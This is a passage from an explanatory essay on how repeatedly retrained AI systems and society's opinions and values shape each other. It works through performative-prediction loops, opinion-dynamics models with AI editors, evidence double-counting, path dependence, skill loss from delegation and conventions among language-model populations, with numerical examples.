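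When $b$ is close to 1, a small change in it moves the resting point a lot. With a signal of 0.05, the loop settles at 0.5 if $b$ is 0.9 and at 1 if $b$ is 0.95. A developer would therefore need a precise estimate of $b$ to predict where the loop settles. In this simple model, three successive versions are enough to calculate $b$.

### Unequal feedback

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives in the stable signal, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. In his example, clicks on an online platform depend 90 per cent on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, yet repeated retraining would eventually rank items by quality.

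This holds when the feedback strength is the same for everything, because retraining then multiplies every signal by the same factor, $1/(1-b)$. With values, it may well differ. People may ask an assistant about some matters far more often than others, and software may build some values into its default settings. Suppose privacy has a stronger signal than convenience but much weaker feedback:

| Value | Stable signal $s$ | Feedback strength $b$ | Resting point $s/(1-b)$ |
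|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Convenience | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

Without the model's influence, people would put privacy first. With it, the loop settles with convenience first by a wide margin. Convenience would come first at any feedback strength for convenience above about 0.47. The loop has only one resting point, so the developer would end with the same order even after starting again with a completely different model.

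Feedback can also spill over from one value to another. If a model's weight on convenience reduces the concern people express for privacy by a fifth of that weight, privacy settles at 0.175 instead of 0.375.

The signal and the feedback strength may also change over time, for instance after a scandal about leaked data. As long as $b$ stays safely below 1, the effect of the first model still fades, but the resting point moves and the loop follows it.

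### Feedback above one

Feedback strength can exceed 1 if people express a stronger version of whatever the model outputs. With $s=0.2$ and $b=1.5$, a first model at 0 is followed by models at 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and then 1.625, which is off the scale.

*Regularisation* can stop this growth. The developer adds a penalty to the loss that makes large values costly, with a strength of $\delta$. Each round of retraining then divides the result by $1+\delta$:

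$$m_{\text{next}} = \frac{s + b\,m}{1+\delta}$$

For positive feedback, the loop now converges whenever $b$ is less than $1+\delta$, and it settles at $s/(1+\delta-b)$. With $\delta=1$, the model in the example settles at 0.4 while people express 0.8, so both stop changing without agreeing. If the developer removed the penalty, the next model would jump to 0.8 and the growth would resume.

The penalty also affects where the loop settles. With $\delta=3$, the same loop settles at only 0.08. The penalty can also change which value comes first. In the privacy and convenience example, $\delta=1$ brings privacy to 0.167 and convenience to 0.16, narrowly restoring the original order. A stronger penalty weakens the model's own values, so people's independent views have more influence.

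The right penalty is hard to choose. Kabra and Patel find one that moves retraining from the stable model to the performative optimum, but calculating it requires knowing how people react. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful equilibria. When the model represents values, someone also has to choose the zero point. Pulling a forecast of video watch time toward zero just makes the forecast more cautious, but zero concern for privacy is a moral position.

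### From predictions to values

These results come from models of prediction, and some of their assumptions fit values poorly. The original theorem assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever a developer deploys it. But people who have used one assistant for ten years may respond to its successor differently from people who have never used an assistant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift along with the model, and finds several possible resting points when the model learns only from users' choices among its own outputs.

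The persuasion experiments measured how far a conversation moved people, but $b$ is the share of a model's value that reappears in its successor's training data, so the experiments can't be used to estimate $b$ for real values. At $b=0.05$, the resting point would be only about 5 per cent above the stable signal, and the loop would have little effect.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* has a more reassuring result for training on text. Suppose a tenth of the text in each round comes from people and the rest from the latest model. The model then converges to the human text without amplifying anything, and the gap between them halves every seven rounds or so. If the developer also keeps all the older text, the gap closes far more slowly. Once many rounds have passed, halving it again takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume that the model doesn't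 influence what people write. If people post paragraphs that an AI drafted for them, part of the "human" text is AI output fed back into training.

Preference training is further from the theorem's assumptions. In iterated RLHF, a small change in the reward model can have large effects. This violates the sensitivity condition, although the cycle may still settle.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the cycle came close to settling. Over four rounds, the learned reward model moved closer to the raters' standard, with little gain after the third. Training on the preference data from all rounds worked best, which the paper attributes to the larger amount of data. The "raters" were a large reward model that never changed, so in Hardt's terms the feedback on their standard was zero. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen if the language model also changed the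 values of the people judging it.

The definition of a stable signal requires only that the signal not depend on the deployed model. Hardt's example is the quality of a video, which a platform would want to recover, but a prejudice that people learned from their parents before any chatbot existed also qualifies. Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining may converge to an unfair stable point. If landlords' reluctance to rent to a minority has a stable signal of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.75, the loop settles at 0.8, as it did for privacy. Removing the prejudice from the first model would make no lasting difference, because later models would learn it again from the landlords.

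## How far can one widely used AI move a population's opinions?

The feedback strength $b$ in the last section summed up a society in one number. But people also influence each other, so an opinion that one person picks up from an AI can reach others who never use it. Models of *opinion dynamics* specify how each person's opinion changes when they hear other people's. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Opinion dynamics* that researchers often formalise individual values much as they do opinions, so these models are a reasonable place to start.

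### Three people and an AI

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give weights of 90, 20 and 40 to privacy on the scale from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. Ben is friends with Ana and Chloe, who don't know each other.

In the *DeGroot model*, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own. In symbols, $x(t+1)=Wx(t)$, where $x(t)$ lists everyone's opinions in round $t$, and each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights one person gives to everyone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each give half the weight to their own opinion and split the rest among their friends. After one round, Ana is at 55, Ben at 42.5 and Chloe at 30. They eventually all agree on 42.5. This is below their original average because both women listen to Ben, so his starting opinion counts for half the result.

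A connected group like this one always reaches agreement in the DeGroot model, which real societies seldom do. Two later models allow for lasting disagreement. In the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, people stay partly attached to the opinion they started with, known as their innate opinion. If $\lambda$ is a person's *stubbornness*, then

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{weighted average of what person } i \text{ hears})$$

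With a stubbornness of 0.3, Ana settles at about 61, Ben at 36 and Chloe at 38. In *bounded-confidence* models, people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. If the limit is 25 points and everyone within it counts equally, Ben and Chloe meet at 30 and Ana stays at 90.

An AI that always advises 80 now joins them, and all three give it 5 per cent of the weight. In the DeGroot model, they all end up at 80, whatever they thought at first, although closing nine tenths of the gap takes about 45 rounds. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the same AI raises each of them by only 5 or 6 points, because their innate opinions pull them back in every round. In the bounded-confidence model, only Ana listens to it. An AI that advised 50 would lose Ana but gradually win over Ben and Chloe, so an AI might need to stay close to people's opinions to move them far.

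How far the AI can move people therefore depends heavily on how stubborn they are. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Noah Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's remark that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only one researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. But much of that work concerned small groups. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that records following real opinions over a long time are scarce. Nobody knows how stubborn a whole society is about its values.

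These models predict where opinions will go, but none provides a standard for judging whether 42.5 is a better weight for privacy than 80.

### An AI that edits what people write

An AI can influence a population without giving advice. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied AI that edits what people write to each other, as LinkedIn's post-improvement feature did for more than two years. They gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including gun control, feminism and atheism. They asked the models to improve each post, or turn an argument into a post, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

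The edits shifted opinions in consistent directions. When a version of Google's Gemma model improved posts on six topics, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. A model's stated opinion only roughly predicted the direction of its edits (correlation 0.41). The models expressed favourable views of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts about it less favourable. A developer who checks only a model's stated opinions could miss this kind of bias.

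The classifiers matched human labels for about 87 per cent of the original posts, so some apparent shifts in opinion may just be changes in tone. But the scores did respond to real changes in slant. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to take a more conservative viewpoint, the edits became less favourable to abortion, and eventually unfavourable.

To see what such edits could do to a population, they put an AI editor into the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People now see each other's opinions only after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion $x$ into

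$$f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

where $m$ is the share of the original opinion that it keeps and $\nu$ is its *neutral point*, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged. With $m=0.8$ and $\nu=70$, a post that expresses 40 comes out as 46, and one that expresses 90 comes out as 86. The effect is the same as if everyone had an additional, invisible friend who always thinks 70.

Suppose the public's average is 40. Editing everyone's opinion once adds 6 points to the average, which is the AI's *one-off bias*. But people who read the edited posts change their minds a little and write new posts, and the AI edits those too. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average eventually rises by the one-off bias multiplied by

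$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ and $m=0.8$, this is 0.7 divided by 0.44, or about 1.6, so the public's average rises by about 9.5 points instead of 6.

A network doesn't always amplify bias. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the factor is 0.83, so the lasting shift is smaller than the one-off bias. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the factor stays below about 2.3 however light the edits are. The average also can't go past the AI's neutral point. If people had no stubbornness, they would end up at 70 and stay there.

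Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the edits they had measured from Gemma. On abortion, with 60 per cent of users letting the AI edit their posts, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest value across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The ratio can be high just because the one-off bias is tiny, so 8.9 doesn't mean opinion moved a long way.

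The simulation assumes that users who adopt the AI accept every edit. This may be close to the truth, since the UK adults in the study of AI writing assistance left most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged. But nobody has measured the amplification on a real platform. The model also assumes that the AI can't affect people's innate opinions. These opinions serve as the stable signal from the last section, but they may be less independent of the AI in people who have used it since childhood.

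### Retraining the editor

In that model, the AI stays the same while opinions change. To close the loop, suppose a developer keeps resetting the AI's neutral point to the public's current average, but training adds a small slant $d$ each time, perhaps because raters prefer text that sounds positive. The public then settles at

$$\bar{x}=\bar{x}_0+\frac{(1-\lambda)(1-m)}{\lambda}\,d$$

where $\bar{x}_0$ is its average innate opinion. At this point, two forces balance. The posts that people read are on average $(1-m)d$ higher than what people think, and this pulls opinion up with weight $1-\lambda$. Innate opinions pull it back down with weight $\lambda$.

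The table compares this with a fixed AI whose neutral point is 5 points above the innate average. In both cases, $m$ is 0.8 and the slant is 5 points.

| Stubbornness | Shift with a fixed AI | Shift with a retrained AI | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 4.5 | 49.0 | 0.91 |

The fixed AI cannot move the public more than 5 points. The retrained AI's neutral point stays 5 points ahead of the public, so as stubbornness approaches zero, the shift grows until it reaches the end of the scale. The last column gives the feedback strength for the AI's neutral point, assuming opinions settle before each retraining. The feedback is stronger when people are less stubborn, even though the AI edits their posts in the same way.

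If training adds no slant, the public's average opinion stays at its innate level however often the developer retrains. A bias in only the first version would fade. In this model, the danger comes from a slant that every round of training adds again, even if it is too small to notice in a single version.

Retraining can also make people's opinions more alike. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that influences people's opinions through its predictions and then learns from those opinions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* explains that even perfectly accurate predictions strongly homogenise opinions in this model. So even if a developer shows that an AI describes the public accurately, the AI may still be influencing people's opinions.

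### Counting the same evidence twice

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity that has a true value, such as the share of leaked medical records that criminals use for blackmail. In each round, every person makes a new measurement with some random error and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs, and people take its answer into account in the next round.

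People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier. The AI, in turn, learns from their beliefs as if it had never influenced them. Both therefore count the same evidence again each time they learn from each other.

Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\tau_A$ the trust that the AI places in each person, and $\tau_P$ the trust that each person places in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The outcome changes at the threshold

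$$(N-1)\,\tau_A\,\tau_P=1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, it is 4, so ten round trips multiply confidence about a million times. The evidence from people's own measurements grows only in proportion to the number of measurements, so new evidence soon has almost no effect and beliefs freeze close to where the first measurements put them. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with a factor of 1.1, and every one settled on a false value. Below the threshold, the repeated evidence fades and beliefs converge to the truth.

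As printed, their theorem is that people's *private* averages fail to converge to the truth. That can't be right, because a private average contains only the person's own measurements and so converges to the truth whatever the AI does. The theorem must be about people's *aggregate* beliefs, which combine their own evidence with the AI's answer and are the subject of the proof. People in this model therefore keep the evidence that would correct them but give it almost no weight.

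The theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a belief as false if it differs from the truth at all. If 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out, and the frozen belief would be wrong by roughly a tenth of one person's typical error. On moral questions, people may well share errors because they grew up with the same prejudices. Shared errors don't cancel out, but they would also make the average of people's private views wrong.

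Qiu and colleagues call their threshold a relatively weak condition, since with 100 people, trust just above 0.1 both from people to the AI and from the AI to people meets it. The low threshold depends on the AI growing more confident with every person it learns from. If the AI instead averages its users, so that its trust in each is $1/(N-1)$, the factor equals people's trust in the AI. Beliefs would then freeze only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. They acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more as a group gets larger.

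They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 agents, whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that saw the group's beliefs and reported a combined view. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme or the other. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began on both sides with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

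The instructions probably caused part of this result. They described the authority as an expert, required it to adopt one of the group's existing beliefs, and told the agents to take an unambiguous stance rather than call the issue complex. Language models may also be unusually easy to influence. When He and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to discussions among copies of five different language models, they estimated an average stubbornness of only 0.02 to 0.18. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation, so we can't tell from it whether evidence would have stopped the convergence.

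### Evidence that arrives only once

On many moral questions, people don't keep receiving independent evidence. They may have a few formative experiences and then mostly hear each other's views. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this situation. Each person receives one noisy but unbiased signal about the truth, then listens only to other people, as in the DeGroot model, and to an AI that learns from people's current beliefs. The outside standard is the average of all the original signals, which is the best estimate anyone could make from them.

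If the opinions of Ana, Ben and Chloe were signals of this kind, the best estimate would be 50, and their conversations alone would take them to 42.5. Suppose they also give a fifth of the weight to an AI that learns equally from all three, starting with their original opinions. If the AI keeps nine tenths of its previous answer in each round, they eventually agree on 47.5. If it keeps only a tenth, they agree on about 43.9. The AI that updates slowly preserves more of their original opinions, while the one that updates quickly mostly learns opinions that Ben has already influenced.

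The main theorem in the paper concerns a majority and a minority who each talk mostly among themselves. A developer is unlikely to know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that would bring the final consensus closer to the standard in every case within a plausible range. They prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but above a certain speed there are practically none.

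Giving one group more weight in training can backfire. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and gets more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus worse. Favouring the minority helps only when segregation is moderate. With low segregation it overcorrects, and with high segregation the two groups hear too little from each other to keep the AI's answers in check.

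The number of AI systems also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global AI with several local ones, each trained on and used mainly by people with first-hand knowledge of a topic. The local systems always improve on having no AI. Replacing them with a single global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

These results are about knowledge, and they assume the original signals are correct on average. For them to apply to values, people's moral reactions would have to be right on average before they discussed them with anyone. If most people started with the same prejudice, the standard would contain it.

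### When conditions change

The model by Tomašev and colleagues, which the first section simplified for its privacy example, places the standard in people's *environment*, meaning the set of values that works best under current conditions. Each person has their own assistant, which holds them close to their past values, so the assistants don't push everyone toward the same opinion.

Let $V$ be a person's values, $M$ the assistant's estimate of them and $E$ the environment. Leaving out random exploration and other people's influence, they change in each step by

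$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=r(V-M)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence on the person, $w$ is how fast the person learns from experience, and $r$ is how fast the assistant learns about the person.

If the environment stays fixed, $V$ and $M$ both converge to $E$, whatever their starting values. Even a little learning from experience is enough to cause this, and the assistant only slows it down. With the default settings of $\alpha=0.1$, $r=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, the gap between a person's values and the environment eventually halves about every 32 steps, compared with about every 14 without the assistant.

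If the environment keeps moving at a steady speed $v$, the person never catches up and stays behind by

$$\frac{\alpha+r}{r\,w}\,v$$

With the default settings, the lag equals 40 steps of the environment's movement, compared with 20 steps without the assistant. The environment moves 0.002 per step, measured as straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each of the 60 values, so the lag is 0.08. Raising the assistant's influence to 0.5 would increase the lag to 120 steps, or 0.24.

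The person is unlikely to notice this lag, because their values differ from the assistant's estimate by only $v/r$, or 0.02, however strong the assistant's influence is. At that distance, people in the model use the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. This is the "trust trap" described in the first section. Increasing the assistant's influence from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the lag but leaves people's reliance on the assistant unchanged. Flattery could make the trap worse by hiding larger gaps. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people with the weaker assistant recovered quickly, while those with the stronger one stayed poorly adapted and kept using it.

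The environment is a standard for what works, which may differ from what is right. It can reward cruelty or conformity, and Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social processes may sometimes be morally necessary.

People also shape their own environment through laws and institutions. In an extension of the model, the environment moves toward the public's average values as well as changing for outside reasons. If this pull has a strength of 0.05, the environment changes at half its original speed when people have no assistants, and at a third when they use the default ones. The lag of people with assistants then falls from 0.08 to about 0.027, which makes them look better adapted, but only because the environment is now moving toward their values.

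## Can the same society end up with different values depending on how it starts?

In most of the models so far, the starting point matters less over time. Hardt's loop, for example, settles at the same value whatever the first model was, as long as the feedback strength is below 1. But in those models, a value's influence grows only in proportion to its support. If a value that is slightly ahead attracts more than its share of new support, its lead grows, and two societies with the same people and the same technology can end up with very different values. The final state then shows *path dependence*, meaning it depends on the starting point or on early accidents.

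### Early luck

The *Pólya urn*, a simple game named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how early accidents can have lasting effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each turn, a player draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The first draw changes the share of red balls from 50 per cent to either 33 or 67 per cent. The thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the share settles down, but nobody can predict where, because every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Of a hundred urns, about ten would end up more than 90 per cent red. Someone who saw only one of those ten might well look for a reason why red was better, even though the result was due to chance.

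In this urn, red's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share, so a lead tends to last but not to grow. A lead does tend to grow if we instead draw three balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and add a ball of whichever colour came up more often. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls then has about a 65 per cent chance of gaining the new ball. Over time the urn becomes almost entirely red or almost entirely blue. An even split is also a resting point, but an unstable one. Near 50 per cent, each extra percentage point of share raises a colour's chance of gaining the next ball by about 1.5 points. A resting point is unstable whenever this number, the *slope*, is above 1.

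The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this idea to competing technologies in 1989. In his model, users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people choose it, for instance because a popular technology improves faster. Economists call this *increasing returns*. Suppose a user's own preference is worth 10 points and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to it. At first, people choose their favourites, and A's lead rises and falls like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on and the market is *locked in*. On average, one of the technologies reaches this point after 121 users, and which one depends only on the order in which users arrive.

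In Arthur's model, each technology would end up with half the market if there were no increasing returns. Increasing returns lead one technology to win, and it may be the one that would have served people less well in the long run. Economists disagree about how often this has happened. The QWERTY keyboard is a standard example, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence of its inferiority was weak.

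In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend Arthur's point to AI. They argue that the timing, scale and interface of an AI system's release may influence which of several stable arrangements a society settles into, and that a bad one may be hard or impossible to leave.

### Running the same society several times

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a winner was lucky or good. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got around this problem with an experiment called Music Lab. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were placed in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded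 each song. Every world started with no downloads and had the same kind of participants.

Popular songs led by wider margins in these worlds than among people who chose independently, and which songs became popular varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another.

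Quality still mattered. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well. But a song in their top five had only about an even chance of reaching the top five in a given world. If we treat the independent ranking as the stable signal, social influence preserved it at the extremes and blurred it in between. (The researchers later inverted the rankings in some worlds, to see whether the better songs would recover.)

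In 2019, Michael Macy and colleagues used the same design to study political opinions. Across two experiments, 4,581 Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues that had no established party line. In eight worlds, participants saw which party's supporters had so far agreed more with each statement, and in two control worlds they did not. *The marginal majority effect*, which uses data from this study, notes that participants never learned how large the difference between the parties was, so a lead of one point had the same effect as a lead of thirty.

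The parties ended up much further apart in the eight worlds than in the controls, but a position that Democrats adopted in one world could become a Republican position in another. Someone who saw only one world could have explained its pattern by the parties' deeper values, and could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily had they seen a different world.

*The marginal majority effect* gives the condition for such a lead to last. A Republican lead in agreement with a statement can sustain itself if Republicans are more likely than Democrats to agree once people see that lead. If a Democratic lead on the same statement can also sustain itself, the early answers determine which lead lasts.

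In both experiments, people began with weak opinions on the subject. No one has run a similar experiment on long-held values, such as disapproval of cruelty, and these probably depend less on early accidents. New questions, such as whether an assistant should be able to read its user's medical records, are closer to what Macy and colleagues studied.

### When preferences follow the model

In these experiments, people influenced each other but the songs and statements stayed the same. In a loop between AI and society, the options change too, because developers retrain the model on what people choose.

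Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens if users pick their favourites from a model's outputs and developers train the next model only on those picks. If users' preferences never change, as the paper assumes, the models converge on the outputs users like best among those the first model could produce. Two developers with different first models would therefore reach the same result, unless one of those models couldn't produce the users' favourite.

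Wei and colleagues let the preferences change as well. Each round has four steps:

1. The model produces several candidate outputs.
2. The user picks one, and is more likely to pick an output that matches their current preferences.
3. The developer trains the next model on these picks, possibly mixed with *reference data*, which stay the same in every round.
4. The user's preferences move toward the average output of the new model.

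If $r(x)$ measures how well an output $x$ matches the user's preferences, the user picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\tau r(x_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau r(x_j)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the *sharpness* of choice. At a sharpness of 0, users pick at random. The higher the sharpness, the more reliably they pick the best match.

For example, suppose an assistant's advice on app permissions puts either privacy or convenience first. The two kinds of advice have *orthogonal* features, which means that liking one implies nothing about liking the other. Users compare two answers at a time, the sharpness is 1, and preferences adapt immediately, so users like each kind of advice in proportion to how often the model gives it. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that put privacy first. Both answers do so with probability $p^2$, and then the user has to pick one of them. With probability $2p(1-p)$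 there is one answer of each kind, and the user picks the privacy answer with probability $1/(1+e^{1-2p})$. The next model's share is therefore

$$p_{\text{next}}=p^2+\frac{2p(1-p)}{1+e^{1-2p}}$$

If the first model puts privacy first in 55 per cent of its answers, the next does so in about 56.2 per cent. The share reaches 86 per cent after ten rounds and 99 per cent after sixteen. If the first model starts at 45 per cent, the share falls at the same rate until privacy-first advice disappears. An even split stays even, but the slope there is 1.25, so any small departure from it grows by about a quarter in each round.

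Users' preferences in this example are weak. They pick the privacy answer from a mixed pair only 52.5 per cent of the time at the start, and would pick it only 73 per cent of the time even after their preferences had moved entirely to privacy. A slight preference is enough because each round of training builds on the last.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every option is a possible end state, however many options there are. If a model produces only one kind of output and users prefer that kind, another round changes nothing. They also prove that an option wins if it starts close enough to complete dominance. In the privacy example, their general proof requires a starting share of about 95 per cent, but the formula shows that anything above 50 per cent is enough.

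Reference data can remove this dependence on the starting point. Suppose a fixed share of each round's training data is split evenly between the two kinds of advice.

| Reference data in each round | End state from 55 per cent | End state from 45 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 94 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 87 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 76 per cent | 24 per cent |
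| 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

Reference data dilute the users' picks, so a reference share of $\rho$ reduces the slope at the even split from 1.25 to $1.25(1-\rho)$. When $\rho$ is above 20 per cent, the slope is below 1, so the even split is stable and the loop reaches it from any start. A smaller share prevents either kind of advice from disappearing, but which one dominates still depends on the first model.

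The loop needs more reference data to have a single end state when users choose more sharply. The threshold in this example is $\tau/(4+\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the sharpness, so it rises to 56 per cent at a sharpness of 5. The paper's general theorem is much stricter, and at a sharpness of 1 it guarantees a single end state only if about 99.7 per cent of the training data is reference data. Wei and colleagues note that the constants behind this condition are worst-case and that developers can use less reference data in practice.

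When a loop includes enough reference data, its outcome depends on those data and not on where it started. If half the training data come from a set in which 70 per cent of the advice puts privacy first, the loop settles at about 75 per cent of advice putting privacy first, whatever the starting share. Whoever selects the reference data therefore strongly influences the outcome.

Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with simulated users and an image generator that produced pictures of ten kinds of things, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90 per cent reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

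This experiment is only a partial test of the theory. Preferences moved 1 per cent of the way toward the model's output in each round, or at most 18 per cent over the whole run. The takeover would have been much the same if preferences had been fixed. The two runs also differed in what users wanted at the start, whereas in the privacy example only the first model differs.

Disagreement among users can prevent one group's preferences from taking over, even without reference data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop in which two groups with different preferences take turns, in random order, picking from the model's outputs. If one group makes 60 per cent of the picks and neither group much likes the other's favourite, the model settles near a 60–40 mixture, whatever the starting shares, as long as the first model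 produces some of both. But the result assumes each group's preferences stay fixed. If both groups gradually came to like whatever the model produced, the disagreement that protects the mixture could fade.

### A boundary that depends on reliance

In the privacy example, the boundary between the two outcomes is a single number, 50 per cent. It can also depend on how much people use AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly decides whether to do a task alone or delegate it. Let $h$ be the person's skill and $a$ the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of tasks that the person delegates. They change over time as

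$$\dot h=h(1-h)\big[(1-q)(1-h)-\Delta\,q\,h\big],\qquad \dot q=\kappa\,q(1-q)\big[(1-h)^2-(1-a)^2\big]$$

The first equation describes a skill that improves with practice and fades with delegation, at a rate set by $\Delta$. In the second, the person delegates more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly they adjust.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 2. Two people start with a skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30 per cent of tasks and the other 40 per cent. The first gets enough practice to overtake the AI, then delegates less and less, and ends up fully skilled. The second falls behind the AI, delegates more, and ends up with no skill, relying on the AI completely. At this starting skill, the boundary between the two outcomes is delegating one third of tasks. If both people had kept their delegation fixed, their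 skills would have settled at 0.54 and 0.43, so the small initial difference becomes extreme only because people adjust how much they delegate in response to performance.

A more skilled AI makes the bad outcome more likely. When the AI's skill is 0.8, even a person who starts out equally skilled loses that skill if they delegate more than 11 per cent of tasks.

The model is about skill, and nobody has tested whether moral judgment fades the same way. If it did, two societies with identical values could be on opposite sides of a boundary because one relied on AI slightly more. A survey of values alone would not detect the difference.

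### Conventions among language models

Researchers can rerun a population of language models as often as they like, which they can't do with a real society. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 copies of the same model at random. In each round, both partners picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its own last five rounds, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

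With three of the four models they tested, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won much more often than others. This happened even with models that had no measurable preference among the letters when the researchers tested single copies, so the favouritism arose from the interaction.

The role of luck depends on the size of the population. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had copies of GPT-4o choose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 copies, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently. In the theory behind the experiment, if each message contains one label, a label with a slight advantage $g$ wins with a probability of about

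$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Ng/\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is how far a listener moves toward each message. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.01, so an undecided agent says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time instead of 50. Eight agents would settle on this label in 60 per cent of runs, and a hundred agents in 99 per cent. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise found that above a certain size, any population that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

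In a society of millions, then, the accidents of individual lives probably cancel out, but an accident that affects many people in the same direction, such as a slant in the first version of a widely used AI, does not.

The outcome also depends on which members have more influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed stronger and weaker models in equal numbers and gave each model its own meaningless label. In all seven model families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When they mixed 12 copies of a larger Claude model with 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81 per cent of the time.

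Once a population has settled on a convention, it normally keeps it unless something disturbs it. Researchers test how stable the convention is by adding *committed* agents, who always use a different one. In a 2018 experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. Among language models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the minority needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which convention the population started with.

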